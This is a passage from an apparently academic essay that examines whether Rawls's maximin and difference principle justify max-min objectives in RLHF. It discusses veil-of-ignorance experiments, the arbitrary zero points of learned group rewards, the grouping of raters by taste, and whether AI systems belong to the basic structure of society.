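| B | 9 | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| C | 14 | −1 | 6.5 |

A person who doesn't know her group has good reason to reject model C, even though it has the highest average, because she shouldn't risk poisoning herself for clearer or more pleasant explanations. But this leaves A and B, and neither is dangerous. Max-min selects A, while a rule that first excludes dangerous models and then maximises the average selects B and protects her from the danger just as well.

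Rawls found the same difficulty in his own argument. Fear of an intolerable outcome supports setting a minimum that no group may fall below, but not raising the lowest group as far as possible once every group is above that minimum. Rawls could then appeal to reciprocity, but the hospital would need a different reason for giving up 4 points in one group to gain half a point in the other.

When the stakes are high, even the best result max-min can guarantee may also be unsatisfactory. If every available model left one group with a reward below zero, max-min would still choose the least dangerous model, while a hospital that set a minimum acceptable reward would use none of them and find another way to explain the doses.

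### What people choose for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people actually choose behind a veil, rather than what they ought to choose, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four players, with an AI assistant that could help some of them. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies the participants believed they were people. Some players had fields with more trees, so they could expect a much larger harvest. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under the first, it would collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Under the second, it would collect as many trees as possible,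 which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The last column covers only people who would have gained by switching principles when the researchers gave them a new field.

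| Study | People recruited | Task | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst off | Effect on keeping one's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | As in study 1, but participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 | No reliable effect |
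| 5 | 235 | As in study 1, but with the principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

The first result is fairly secure, because it appeared in four of the five studies, including the two largest. The size of the effect is much less certain. In study 1, the plausible range for the odds ratio was 2.7 to 37.6, and the larger studies suggest the true value is near the bottom of that range.

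People behind the veil were also more likely to stick with helping the worst off. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off without knowing their field kept that choice when switching would have benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the larger total harvest, of whom 29% and 33% kept their choice. However, the second round was hypothetical, so keeping a choice didn't cost anyone money.

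Weidinger and colleagues also asked why participants chose as they did. In study 1, whether a person mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less than 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates how much more fairness mattered than risk. People explained their choice after making it, and "it was fairer" is close to a description of the choice, whereas the question about risk concerned their attitudes in general. Study 4 is puzzling because the veil made people more likely to help the worst off even when they knew that nobody else in the group was human.

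If fairness was the main motive, the experiments support Rawls's later arguments better than his use of the maximin rule. The conditions for the rule were mostly missing, because there were four known positions, the researchers assigned them at random, and no one could lose more than a £1.50 bonus. Rawls was describing how ideal trustees should reason when their clients' basic liberties are at stake, although Weidinger and colleagues describe him as predicting that people would adopt a maximin strategy behind the veil. Volunteers who help the worst off in a harvesting game may be generous, or may think it fair, without following the maximin rule.

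The wording of the principles seems to have mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with letters and left only the charts, the effect on choices was no longer reliable. They suggest that people need to see a principle in words before they reason morally about it. It's also possible that the phrase "most disadvantaged" prompted some participants to think of fairness, while "as many trees as possible" made the alternative sound greedy. The study was too small, and its result too unclear, to distinguish between these explanations.

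The biggest limitation for max-min is that participants could choose between only two principles. They couldn't ask the assistant to guarantee everyone a decent harvest and then collect as many trees as possible. That option corresponds to restricted utility, the one the maximin rule can't exclude. Weidinger and colleagues note that people favoured such mixed principles in earlier experiments on income distribution, and they recommend offering them in future studies. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they add that the results might change with other uses of AI or in other cultures.

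The harvesting game also lacks the disagreement that leads developers to fit separate rewards. Everyone in the game wanted more trees, so participants agreed about what counted as help and disagreed only about who should get it, whereas raters disagree about which answers are good. An experimenter can hide which field a participant has, but can't make a rater forget that she dislikes long answers. An experimenter could instead assign each participant a taste at random and pay her according to how well the chosen model satisfied it. Participants could then choose between max-min, the highest average, and the highest average subject to a floor.

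## Whether a learned reward can stand in for primary goods

A developer who uses max-min has to identify the worst-off group, even when the groups want different things. MaxMin-RLHF does this by comparing learned rewards, which measure how well answers satisfy each group's preferences. Rawls faced a similar problem because citizens differ in their religions, careers and pleasures, but he refused to compare them by their satisfaction.

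### Why Rawls did not compare satisfaction

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls (1982) defended his refusal to compare people by how satisfied they are. Citizens of a free society disagree about what makes a life good, and he thought they could agree on principles of justice without settling that disagreement. Suppose someone claims that a composer is better off than a banker because she gets more satisfaction from her life. Checking the claim would require a single scale for both lives, and the banker could reasonably reject a scale that suits the composer. But both need liberties, opportunities and income for whatever they want to do, and both can find out who has more income.

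Some economists hoped to build a common scale by treating a person's tastes as part of his circumstances, so that we could ask which combination of tastes and other circumstances anyone would prefer. Rawls replied that people who ranked lives this way would have to be ready to give up any conviction or attachment for a more satisfying one. He called them "bare persons", and he didn't think citizens with real commitments could see themselves like that.

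A rule based on satisfaction also favors people with expensive tastes. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. Measured by primary goods, they are equally well off if they have the same income. Suppose the first person needs 10 units of income for each unit of satisfaction, the second needs 40, and they have 200 to share. A rule that maximizes the lowest satisfaction gives 40 to the first person and 160 to the second, because the second is harder to satisfy.

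Arrow offered the case as a difficulty for Rawls, who accepted its result. Rawls argued that citizens can take responsibility for their aims and adjust them over time to the share of goods they can expect, while society must secure the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a fair share of the other primary goods. People with modest tastes have presumably fitted their wants to their means, and it would be unfair to give them less because others have not. Rawls did not think the strength of a desire was in itself a reason for society to satisfy it.

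The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that people can't help some of their expensive tastes, and that it is unfair to make them bear the cost of those. This objection is serious where a taste is beyond someone's control. However, Rawls needs to claim only that adults who know roughly what they will have can plan around it, not that they chose their tastes.

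### A group that is hard to please

Arrow also described a person who gets little pleasure from anything because of a psychological or physical limitation. If we measure by satisfaction, this person may well be the worst off, and distribution policy will then focus on him even though extra income does him little good.

The same thing can happen with learned rewards. Suppose a hard-to-please group scores two answers at 0.2 and 0.5, while an easily pleased group scores them at 6 and 1. The hard-to-please group has the lower reward whichever answer the model gives, so max-min always picks the second. Compared with the first answer, this raises the lowest reward by 0.3 and lowers the other group's by 5. Max-min therefore satisfies the much weaker preference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the hard-to-please group would choose the second answer only 57% of the time, while members of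 the other group would choose the first more than 99% of the time.

In a test by Mukherjee and colleagues on school mathematics problems, max-min training left one group far below the other. The simulated majority mainly wanted short solutions, and the simulated minority mainly wanted solutions that proceed by guiding questions. The model was trained on the groups' true scores, so there were no errors from reward learning. The minority ended at 0.415 and the majority at 0.784.

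If those scores are comparable, the minority, at 0.415, remained much worse off than the majority, at 0.784, even under an objective that gave the minority priority. But the majority's score came mostly from the length of the answer, while the minority's came mostly from a separate model that graded the questioning style, so the test doesn't show that the minority's result was worse.

A developer could borrow Rawls's argument from responsibility and tell hard-to-please users to adapt. Someone who wants shorter answers can often ask for them. The argument works less well for raters, who had no settled share of anything to plan around when they made their choices. It also doesn't apply to a user who needs simple wording because of a reading disability. Her choices may look exactly like those of someone who merely likes simple prose, so a reward learned from them doesn't separate needs from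 tastes.

### A constant that no choice reveals

A group's low reward might not mean that the group is dissatisfied at all. Suppose we add a constant c to one group's reward for every answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a member of the group prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ becomes

σ((r(y₁) + c) − (r(y₂) + c)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

The constant cancels, so the two rewards give every recorded choice the same probability, and no number of comparisons can show which is correct. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the formula identifies each group's reward only up to a constant that may differ between groups. The constant may also differ between prompts, because raters always compare two answers to the same prompt.

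In ordinary RLHF the constant does no harm, because it raises the expected reward of every possible model by the same amount and so doesn't change which model is best. Under max-min, however, the developer compares one group's reward with another's, and a constant added to only one of them can change which is lower.

Suppose group A scores answers y₁ and y₂ at 1 and 3, and group B scores them at 4 and 1.5. Leave aside the drift penalty, and let p be the probability that the model gives y₂. The expected rewards are then

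A: 1 + 2p  B: 4 − 2.5p

A's reward rises with p and B's falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/3. Both groups then get about 2.33.

Adding 5 to both of A's scores raises A's expected reward to 6 + 2p, which is higher than B's for every p. Max-min then depends only on B's reward, so it sets p to 0 and the model always gives y₁. Nobody's preferences or choices have changed, but the model goes from giving A's members their favourite two times in three to never giving it.

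The table adds three other places to put the zero. "Sums" are the two groups' scores added together.

| Where the zero lies | A's scores for y₁, y₂ | B's scores for y₁, y₂ | Max-min probability of y₂ | Sums for y₁, y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 1, 3 | 4, 1.5 | 2/3 | 5, 4.5 |
| The same, with 5 added to A | 6, 8 | 4, 1.5 | 0 | 10, 9.5 |
| Each group's less-liked answer | 0, 2 | 2.5, 0 | 5/9 | 2.5, 2 |
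| A reference model that gives each answer half the time | −1, 1 | 1.25, −1.25 | 1/2 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| Each group's favourite answer | −2, 0 | 0, −2.5 | 4/9 | −2, −2.5 |

By choosing the constant, a developer can get any value of p from 0 to 1 in this example. More generally, a developer can make any model a max-min choice if no other model beats it for every group at once. The developer subtracts from each group's reward that group's expected score under the chosen model. Every group then scores zero under that model, and no other model gives them all more than zero. Until something fixes the constants, max-min rules out only models that another model beats for every group.

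This problem did not show up in the film case because the two groups had opposite preferences of equal strength. Each group had a reward gap of 2.2 between the comments, so the result was half-and-half whether the zero was set at the less-liked comment, at the favourite or at a reference model that chose evenly between them.

The sums in the table change from row to row, but y₁ always leads by 0.5. Adding a constant to A's reward changes both answers' totals by the same amount, so it can't reverse their order. A developer who maximises the sum, or an average with fixed weights, therefore doesn't need to know the constants. Under the Nash product, the constants can change which answer ranks higher. If one group scores two answers at 2 and 3 and another scores them at 2 and 1, the products are 4 and 3, but adding 5 to the second group's scores makes them 14 and 18.

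Arrow thought Rawls's criterion had an advantage over adding utilities, because finding the worst-off person only requires ranking how well off people are, whereas adding utilities requires a common unit for gains and losses. With learned rewards the advantage is reversed. Raters' choices carry information about the size of the gaps between answers, though a group that chooses carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences than it really has. The choices carry no information about how well off each group is to begin with. Max-min over expected rewards needs both, since the figure of 2/3 depends on the size of each gap and on where each group starts.

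### What each zero assumes

If a developer sets zero reward at each group's least-liked answer, she assumes that all groups are equally badly off when they get their worst answers. That assumption may be reasonable when the only answers are two film comments. But a language model can produce endless bad answers, including pages of gibberish, and the zero moves whenever the developer adds a worse one to the list.

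Measuring each group's gain over the reference model assumes that the reference model already serves all groups equally well. That is probably false if its training text came mostly from people who resemble the majority, and the developer will then distribute improvements without correcting the majority's existing advantage. Using the reference model as the baseline also gives each group a veto when there are only two possible answers and the groups disagree about which is better. In the film case, if the reference model gave the warm comment 90% of the time, any change to that rate would make one group worse off, so max-min would keep it at 90%.

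If the developer sets the zero at each group's favourite, she minimises the largest regret, the amount a group loses by not having a model made for it alone. She also assumes that every group would be equally well off with its own ideal model. In the example, group B can lose more than A (2.5 against 2), so this zero gives y₂ less often than the others do, except the one that adds 5 to A. A group that would gain little even from an ideal model would get little weight, which answers Arrow's worry about the person incapable of pleasure. That might be the wrong answer, though, if the group gains little because no available model can do much for it.

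Another possibility is to set the zero using something outside the set of answers. *The Sign Estimator* assumes an "outside option" that is worth 0 to every user, which could mean getting no answer at all. The assumption is harmless there because the method is only meant to recover how the population's average utility ranks the alternatives. It would matter a great deal under max-min, because going without a medical answer is a much larger loss to someone who can't telephone a doctor than to someone who can.

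Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify a zero point for the rewards in MaxMin-RLHF. Their algorithm compares the learned rewards without subtracting a baseline or rescaling. Other measures in the paper do use baselines. The alignment gap is a form of regret, and the win rates compare each trained model with the original one. These measures can conflict with the training objective. At p = 2/3 in the example, the two groups have equal rewards, but group A falls 0.67 short of its ideal and group B falls 1.67 short.

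Their appendix does assume that a reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and answer. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same assumption and say that it restricts the rewards enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. It does so only by setting the reward's zero at the point where every feature is zero. Suppose one feature is an answer's length, and A's reward falls by 0.01 for every word while B's ignores length. If the feature counts words from zero, a 200-word answer lowers A's reward by 2 points. If it counts words above or below 300, the same answer raises A's reward by 1 point. A's reward is 3 points higher under the second count, though A's choices and B's scores are the same under both. In a real reward model, the features come from inside a neural network, and nobody chose their zeros to reflect how well off people are.

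To calculate how much data max-min training needs, Mukherjee and colleagues use a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal model spreads its probability most widely over answers. With β = 1 and an even reference model, A's ideal model gives A's favourite answer 88% of the time and B's gives B's favourite 92% of the time, so the lemma implies that A has the lowest reward. Adding 5 to A's scores leaves both ideal models unchanged, but B now has the lowest reward under every policy. The lemma therefore can't hold for every choice of constants added to the groups' scores.

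A misplaced zero point in the learned rewards might also explain some of the experimental results. In the version of the film-review test where the majority wanted short reviews, the researchers used a formula to give each group a true score. They then labelled the higher-scoring review in each pair as preferred, without recording how high the scores were or how far apart. Max-min training on the true scores brought both groups above 0.8. With learned rewards, the majority ended below the minority at every mixture they tried. With a 1% minority, the majority scored 0.445 and the minority 0.590, although the majority had supplied nearly all the data.

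Scarce data can't easily explain why the larger group scored lower. The learned rewards may have rated the majority too high, so that training gave it too little weight, but errors in training could have had the same effect. A developer could test this by adding a constant to one learned reward before training and seeing how much the final model changes.

### What more questions can reveal

More informative feedback can solve some of the problems with learned rewards. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that a developer can learn surprisingly little when each rater makes only one comparison. If everyone mildly prefers answer A, with a reward gap of 0.09, A wins 52% of comparisons. A also won 52% in the earlier population, where four fifths mildly preferred A but the rest preferred B strongly enough that the average reward favoured B. With only one choice from each person, a developer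 can't distinguish the two populations.

Learning from one comparison per rater limits what any method can achieve, even one designed only to produce a high average reward. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem for rewards between 0 and 1, where η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. When η is large, for any rule that uses one comparison per rater, there is some population in which the best possible average is about η/2 times what the rule achieves. If η is 20, a developer could therefore end up with about a tenth of the available welfare.

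Egalitarian objectives depend on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If raters split 50-50 between two answers, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each answer. A developer who cares about the worst off needs to know which, but a single comparison per rater can't distinguish the two cases.

A second comparison from each person helps distinguish indifferent raters from raters with opposing preferences. Suppose each rater judges two similar pairs of comments, and each pair has one warm comment and one short one. If all the raters are indifferent, a rater chooses the same style both times with probability 0.5. If half have a 90% chance of choosing warmth and half have a 10% chance, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the full distribution of rater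 types.

Asking raters for the best of three answers also helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But indifferent raters would pick B as the best a third of the time, while these raters never would. Halpern and colleagues report that such questions reveal essentially everything about the preferences in one class of models.

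Halpern and colleagues conclude that once a developer has recovered the types, she can optimise any social welfare function. For max-min, this holds only if the model of preferences also fixes the zero point of each type's reward. Asking people for a second comparison or a choice among three answers doesn't fix it, because the choice probabilities depend on differences between rewards and stay the same when a constant is added to all of them. The developer can learn from these questions who likes which answer and how strongly, but not who is worse off.

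To learn that, a developer has to ask something other than which answer is better. She could ask people to rate answers on a 100-point scale, as Kirk and colleagues did, but two people who like an answer equally may rate it 60 and 80. Max-min would also give priority to a group that rated harshly, so its members would have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. It would be harder to exaggerate if the question were whether an answer was good enough to use, though fussy people would still say no more often.

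### Weights and needs in the index of primary goods

The index of primary goods also has problems. Arrow pointed out that it contains several goods, so someone has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others. He thought this was in principle as difficult as comparing people's satisfaction. Suppose one position carries an income of 50 and 10 units of authority, and another carries 40 and 20. If a unit of authority counts twice as much as a unit of income, the first position scores 70 and the second 80, so the first is worse off. If income counts twice as much as authority instead, the scores are 110 and 100, so the second is worse off.

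The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in *Disparate Goods and Rawls's Difference Principle* (1979) that Rawls gave no adequate directions for building an index of primary goods, and he proposed a version of the principle that doesn't need one. An index can also conflict with what the worst off want. If authority counts double, a reform that moves them from 40 units of money and 20 of authority to 46 of money and 15 of authority lowers their index from 80 to 76. The reform would then be a loss under the difference principle, even if every one of them would rather have the money.

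In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tried to simplify the problem of weighing primary goods against one another. Because the principles that take priority over the difference principle settle liberties and opportunity, the index has to weigh mainly income, wealth and authority. These usually go together, since people with little authority tend to have low incomes. When they don't, Rawls would ask which combination it would be rational for a representative of the least advantaged group to prefer. He admitted that this relies on intuitive estimates.

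I see no way to make the weights exact under this account, but they are easier to handle than the constants in learned rewards.

An index of primary goods uses a few weights that apply to everyone and that citizens can debate in public, and zero income means the same thing in every social position. A learned reward needs a separate constant for each group, and nobody chose the constants it has.

Primary goods also don't account for differences in what people need. Arrow's example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. By income alone, he is as well off as a healthy person who earns the same. Arrow added that if Rawls put health on the list of primary goods, Rawls would have to weigh health against wealth, which would bring back the problem of comparing people with different preferences.

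Sen generalized the objection in *Equality of What?* (1980). People differ in how much they can do with the same goods. A disabled person may need far more income than others just to move about and, unlike the claret drinker, is not asking society to pay for a taste. Sen concluded that we should compare people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

Rawls first replied by setting the hardest cases aside. In 1982 he assumed that all citizens have physical and mental capacities within a normal range, and suggested that legislatures could decide how much to spend on ordinary medical needs once they knew how common illness and accidents were. In *Justice as Fairness* he added that the index measures what people can expect over a whole life, including a claim to health care. Two people can then have equal shares even if one falls ill and uses much more care. This deals fairly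 well with the haemophiliac, provided the guaranteed care covers his treatment, but not with people whose disabilities are severe and permanent, whom Rawls left for a later extension of the theory.

A learned reward can reflect problems that an index counting only access to the model would miss. If screen readers garble tables, blind users will choose answers without them, and a separate reward for their group will reflect this even if nobody at the company thought of it. But the reward shows only that these users prefer plain text, not how badly a table serves them compared with how badly a long answer serves someone in a hurry.

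A developer could measure that directly in some cases. The hospital described earlier could test what share of each group of patients understands the dose after reading the model's explanation. Suppose the shares are 98% and 80% with one model, and 93% and 90% with another. Max-min selects the second model, and no hidden constant can change the result, because 80% means the same in either group. The measure is closer to Sen's capabilities than to Rawls's primary goods, and it covers only one thing that patients need from an answer. It can also be used equally well to maximise the average, as Arrow observed of any single measure that everyone accepts. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 89% with the first model and 91.5% with the second, so both rules select the second. If the first group were nine times as large, the first model would have the higher average, 96.2% to 92.7%, and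 the hospital would need a reason beyond the measure to prefer the second.

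## Whether rater groups are social positions, and a model a basic institution

Even with a measure that means the same thing for everyone, like the hospital's test of whether patients understand a dose, a developer has to decide how to group people before looking for the group with the lowest score. MaxMin-RLHF groups raters who make similar choices. Rawls grouped citizens by their starting places in society and applied his principle to all the main institutions together.

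### How Rawls finds the least advantaged

In §16 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls observes that we could divide a society into endless positions, such as farmers, dairy farmers, wheat farmers and farmers working on large tracts of land. No theory could weigh the claims of so many groups, so he looks for a few positions more basic than the rest. He chooses the starting places that people are born into and that institutions favour or disfavour. He sets aside positions that people enter voluntarily, because he accepts inequalities that arise from free choices under just institutions.

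For the most part, each person holds two relevant positions. One is equal citizenship, which everyone shares and from which we judge basic liberties and matters of common interest, such as public health. The other, which the difference principle uses, is the person's place in the distribution of income and wealth. Rawls lets income and wealth stand for authority too, since the three usually go together.

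The least advantaged are roughly the people who have had the worst luck in the class they were born into, their natural talents and what happens to them over the course of life. Rawls offers two ways to identify them in practice, though he admits that any procedure will be "somewhat ad hoc". We could pick a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and count everyone with about that income and wealth or less. Or we could count everyone with less than half the median. If an unskilled worker earns $24,000 and the median income is $40,000, a person with $22,000 is among the least advantaged by the first definition but not by the second.

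Either way the group contains many people, some of whom may gain from a reform while others lose. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that philosophers usually read the difference principle as leximin, whereas Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a group larger than the strictly worst off. If a reform changes the incomes of three poor people from $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000 to $9,000, $19,000 and $23,000, leximin rejects it because the poorest member loses $1,000, but a rule that averages over the group accepts it because the average rises by $2,000.

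Max-min over group rewards also averages within each group, which in this respect makes it closer to Rawls than the egalitarian rule is. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that all of Rawls's illustrations of the principle use the average expectations of social classes. The disagreement is therefore about how to form the groups.

Rawls says race and sex can also define relevant positions when a society bases unequal basic rights on fixed characteristics. If men have more basic rights than women, we have to judge this inequality from women's standpoint, and it is just only if it benefits women and they could accept it. He thought such inequalities seldom if ever pass this test, so a just society would ordinarily need only the positions defined by citizenship and income class. Existing societies may also need positions defined by race and sex. A developer who checks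 how a model treats women or a racial minority therefore has some support in §16, provided the groups' rights are unequal. Groups of raters who merely prefer different answers don't count as relevant positions on this basis.

### Groups formed by taste

A taste for short answers is not a starting place in Rawls's sense, because the main institutions of society don't give people better or worse prospects for having it, even though they may not have chosen it. The developer also chooses how many groups the clustering step finds, which raises the difficulty with the farmers again.

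Rawls's remarks on free trade suggest how he would treat groups of raters who share a taste. Workers in an industry that depends on tariffs may lose when a country removes the tariffs. Rawls would still allow free trade if it were better from the standpoint of equal citizens or the least advantaged. The country can ease the workers' loss, but that loss alone isn't a sufficient reason to keep the tariffs. Raters who share a taste have at most a claim like the workers'.

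Taste groups can also cut across income classes, so helping the taste group with the lowest reward can harm the poor. In the invented case below, a developer changes a model that serves two taste groups, T1 and T2. One in ten poor people belongs to T1, and the other nine to T2. Everyone else divides evenly between the two. The figures are based on the assumptions that people with the same taste get the same reward whatever their income, and that the rewards are comparable.

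| | T1 | T2 | Poor people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| After the change | 2 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 2.25 |

If the drift penalties are equal, the change is better under max-min because the lowest group's reward rises from 1 to 2. But the poor people's average reward falls from 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.45, while everyone else gains.

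Max-min would still favor the change if the raters were grouped by income. Before the change, the people who are not poor have the lower average reward, and the change raises it from 2 to 2.25. Rawls would have identified the poor by their income before asking how the model affects them. Max-min training gives priority to whichever group has the lowest average reward, so a rich group that dislikes the model's answers comes before a poor group that likes them.

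The taste groups give the poor some protection. If every taste group has a reward of at least 2, any mixture of the groups, including the poor, averages at least 2. The change raised this guaranteed minimum from 1 to 2, which is useful to a developer who knows nothing about users' incomes. But the same guarantee covers the rich and every other set of users, so it gives the poor no priority.

A cluster can also coincide with a social position. People who want simple wording might mostly be people who left school early, and a developer could find out by asking raters about their education and income. But a single reward fitted to all poor raters would average their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues showed for pooled rewards in general, and so would mostly reflect the nine in ten who belong to T2. The poor members of T1 would be a neglected minority within the group the developer meant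 to help.

### Single transactions and whole economies

In §14 Rawls warns against requiring that every change, "considered as a single transaction viewed in isolation, be in itself just". If one party to a sale made under fair laws later regrets the price, we ask whether the laws of property, tax and contract benefit the least advantaged overall, not whether that sale did. When the institutions are just and people follow the rules, the resulting distribution is just too, whatever it is. Rawls sees a practical advantage in not having to keep track of the changing positions of particular people.

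Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, which applies when someone has a stock of goods to divide among definite people with known desires and needs. These people didn't produce the goods together and have no prior claims on them. In such cases he finds it natural to divide the goods by desire and need, or even to maximise total satisfaction, unless we prefer equality. Max-min training looks more like this problem, because the developer has a set of possible models, a record of what raters like, and groups that need not have cooperated in anything. So on Rawls's account, the developer might reasonably choose the utilitarian rule that the difference principle was supposed to replace.

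Rawls repeated the restriction in his 1974 article for economists. He described the criterion as a macro principle rather than a micro one, and said that small-scale cases, such as how a university should treat its students, presumably need other principles. A model's answer to one user is small-scale. The model as a whole may not be, because a developer sets its behaviour once for a very large number of conversations.

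*Transparency as design publicity* compares a decision-making algorithm to an institution, and each decision to a transaction under that institution's rules. We would then judge the algorithm by its overall performance and accept individual decisions that follow consistently from the algorithm. Max-min fits this comparison fairly well, since it averages a group's reward over all prompts and doesn't penalize an occasional bad answer separately.

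However, according to the same paper, Rawls requires economic institutions *as a whole*, including taxation, to maximise the expectations of the worst off. A loan algorithm covers many loans but is only a small part of an economy. If a bank's algorithm charges poor borrowers more, the tax system might compensate them, and Rawls's principle would apply to the combined result. So even if the algorithm is an institution in its own right, it doesn't follow that it has to satisfy the principle separately.

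Much of the dispute over "Rawlsian" algorithms comes from ignoring this difference of scale. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) says that Rawls's account can inform measures of fairness but isn't meant to govern every algorithmic decision. It also observes that much of the research on fair algorithms looks at differences between groups, whereas the difference principle looks at how well off the worst-off group is in absolute terms. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) therefore overstate the agreement when they write, in *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, that AI researchers and developers have "uniformly adopted" a definition on which a technology is fair if it performs as well as possible for the least advantaged.

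A more pessimistic essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) starts from Rawls's restriction of fairness to the basic structure and considers whether some unfairness may always be part of algorithms. The restriction alone can't support that conclusion, because a principle that doesn't apply to loan software can't show that the software is unfair. Rawls also expected other principles to cover what his own left out.

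### Why separate choices need not add up

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that even if every system does the best it can for its own worst-off group, society as a whole may not, and that many proposals for Rawlsian algorithms assume otherwise without stating it. If this is right, a defender of max-min who accepts that the difference principle applies to society as a whole cannot count on satisfying it one system at a time.

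For example, two systems affect the incomes of two groups, and each system offers a choice between an equal and an unequal split.

| | Equal split | Unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 3 and 3 | 2 and 7 |
| Second system | 3 and 3 | 7 and 2 |
| Total | 6 and 6 | 9 and 9 |

Considered separately, each system should use the equal split, because its lowest figure is 3 rather than 2. Both groups then end up with 6. If both systems used the unequal split, both groups would have 9. The two unequal splits favor different groups, so each group loses less under one system than it gains under the other.

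The developers can't easily correct this by each considering the groups' totals separately. If the second system uses the equal split, an unequal split in the first produces totals of 5 and 10, which is worse for the lowest group than the 6 and 6 produced if both systems split equally. Each developer therefore has a Rawlsian reason to keep the equal split as long as the other does. Someone has to change both systems together, which is a reason for assigning the difference principle to a legislature, as Rawls did.

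Separate max-min choices can fail in principle but might still work well in most realistic cases, depending on whether the same people would lose each time. Imagine ten systems in a large society, each able to give everyone 3 or to give 2 to half the people and 7 to the other half. Separate max-min choices give everyone 3 each time, for a total of 30. If each system instead gives 7 to a random half, chosen independently, about 95% of people end up with more than 30, and the lowest tenth average 31.7.

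Which splits are better now depends on who counts as the least advantaged. About one person in a thousand loses all ten times and gets only 20, so leximin favours the equal splits. If the least advantaged are the lowest tenth taken together, which is closer to Rawls's definition, the unequal splits are better.

In practice the losses are unlikely to be independent. A low credit score can affect where a person lives as well as what she pays for a loan, and people who start poor are more likely to have a low score. If the same half of society lost under all ten systems, its members would have 20 instead of 30, and the separate max-min choices would have protected them. Franke's argument therefore shows only that nobody can tell from one system alone whether max-min harms the poor, which depends on what the other systems do to the same people.

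Franke's article drew a reply in the same journal a few months later. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may reduce inequality more than Rawlsian algorithms. In the example, a society with only the first system could choose the split of 2 and 7, tax the second group 2.5 and transfer the money, leaving both groups with 4.5 instead of 3. The poor would be better off even though the software would have failed a max-min test.

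### Whether AI has joined the basic structure

The strongest reply to these objections is that some AI systems are now part of the basic structure. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) notes that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, and argues that people and technology now shape major institutions together. For example, if credit-scoring software rates a borrower as a risk, the lender charges him more. The higher price makes him more likely to default, so the software helps to produce the outcome it predicted.

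Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to a practice, and thinks both apply to some AI systems. The first is background justice. Many transactions that seem fair one at a time can add up to great inequality, until some people are so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions such as taxation have to counteract this tendency. Algorithms now help decide who gets welfare payments, loans and insurance, so they can counteract it or make it worse.

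The second ground is that a model can deeply affect people's life chances. Courts use risk scores in decisions about bail and parole, police forces use predictions to decide where to send officers, and public agencies use software to decide who gets housing. These decisions affect a person's liberty, home and income, which are much closer to Rawls's concerns than the style of a film review.

The argument is convincing for systems like these but harder to extend to a general-purpose language model. Gabriel considers search engines and recommendation systems, which influence what people believe and want. Their effect is probably deep enough, but he is less sure that these systems play a part in background justice, and he calls the case for a wider extension "somewhat inconclusive". A language model's status may depend on its use. The same model could write film comments for one customer and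 assess benefit claims for another, and only the second use clearly belongs to an institution that distributes income.

Philosophers also disagree about what the basic structure includes. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one view on which it includes only legally coercive institutions, not private corporations, and another on which inclusion depends on how deeply an institution affects people. On the first view, a company's chatbot would fall outside the basic structure, however many people relied on it. On the second, it could be part of it if people needed it to find work or deal with the government.

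Even a system inside the basic structure doesn't have to satisfy the difference principle on its own, because Rawls judged the parts of that structure by their joint effect. Competitive markets are one part, for example, but he let them set wages without regard to need and gave a branch of government the task of guaranteeing a minimum.

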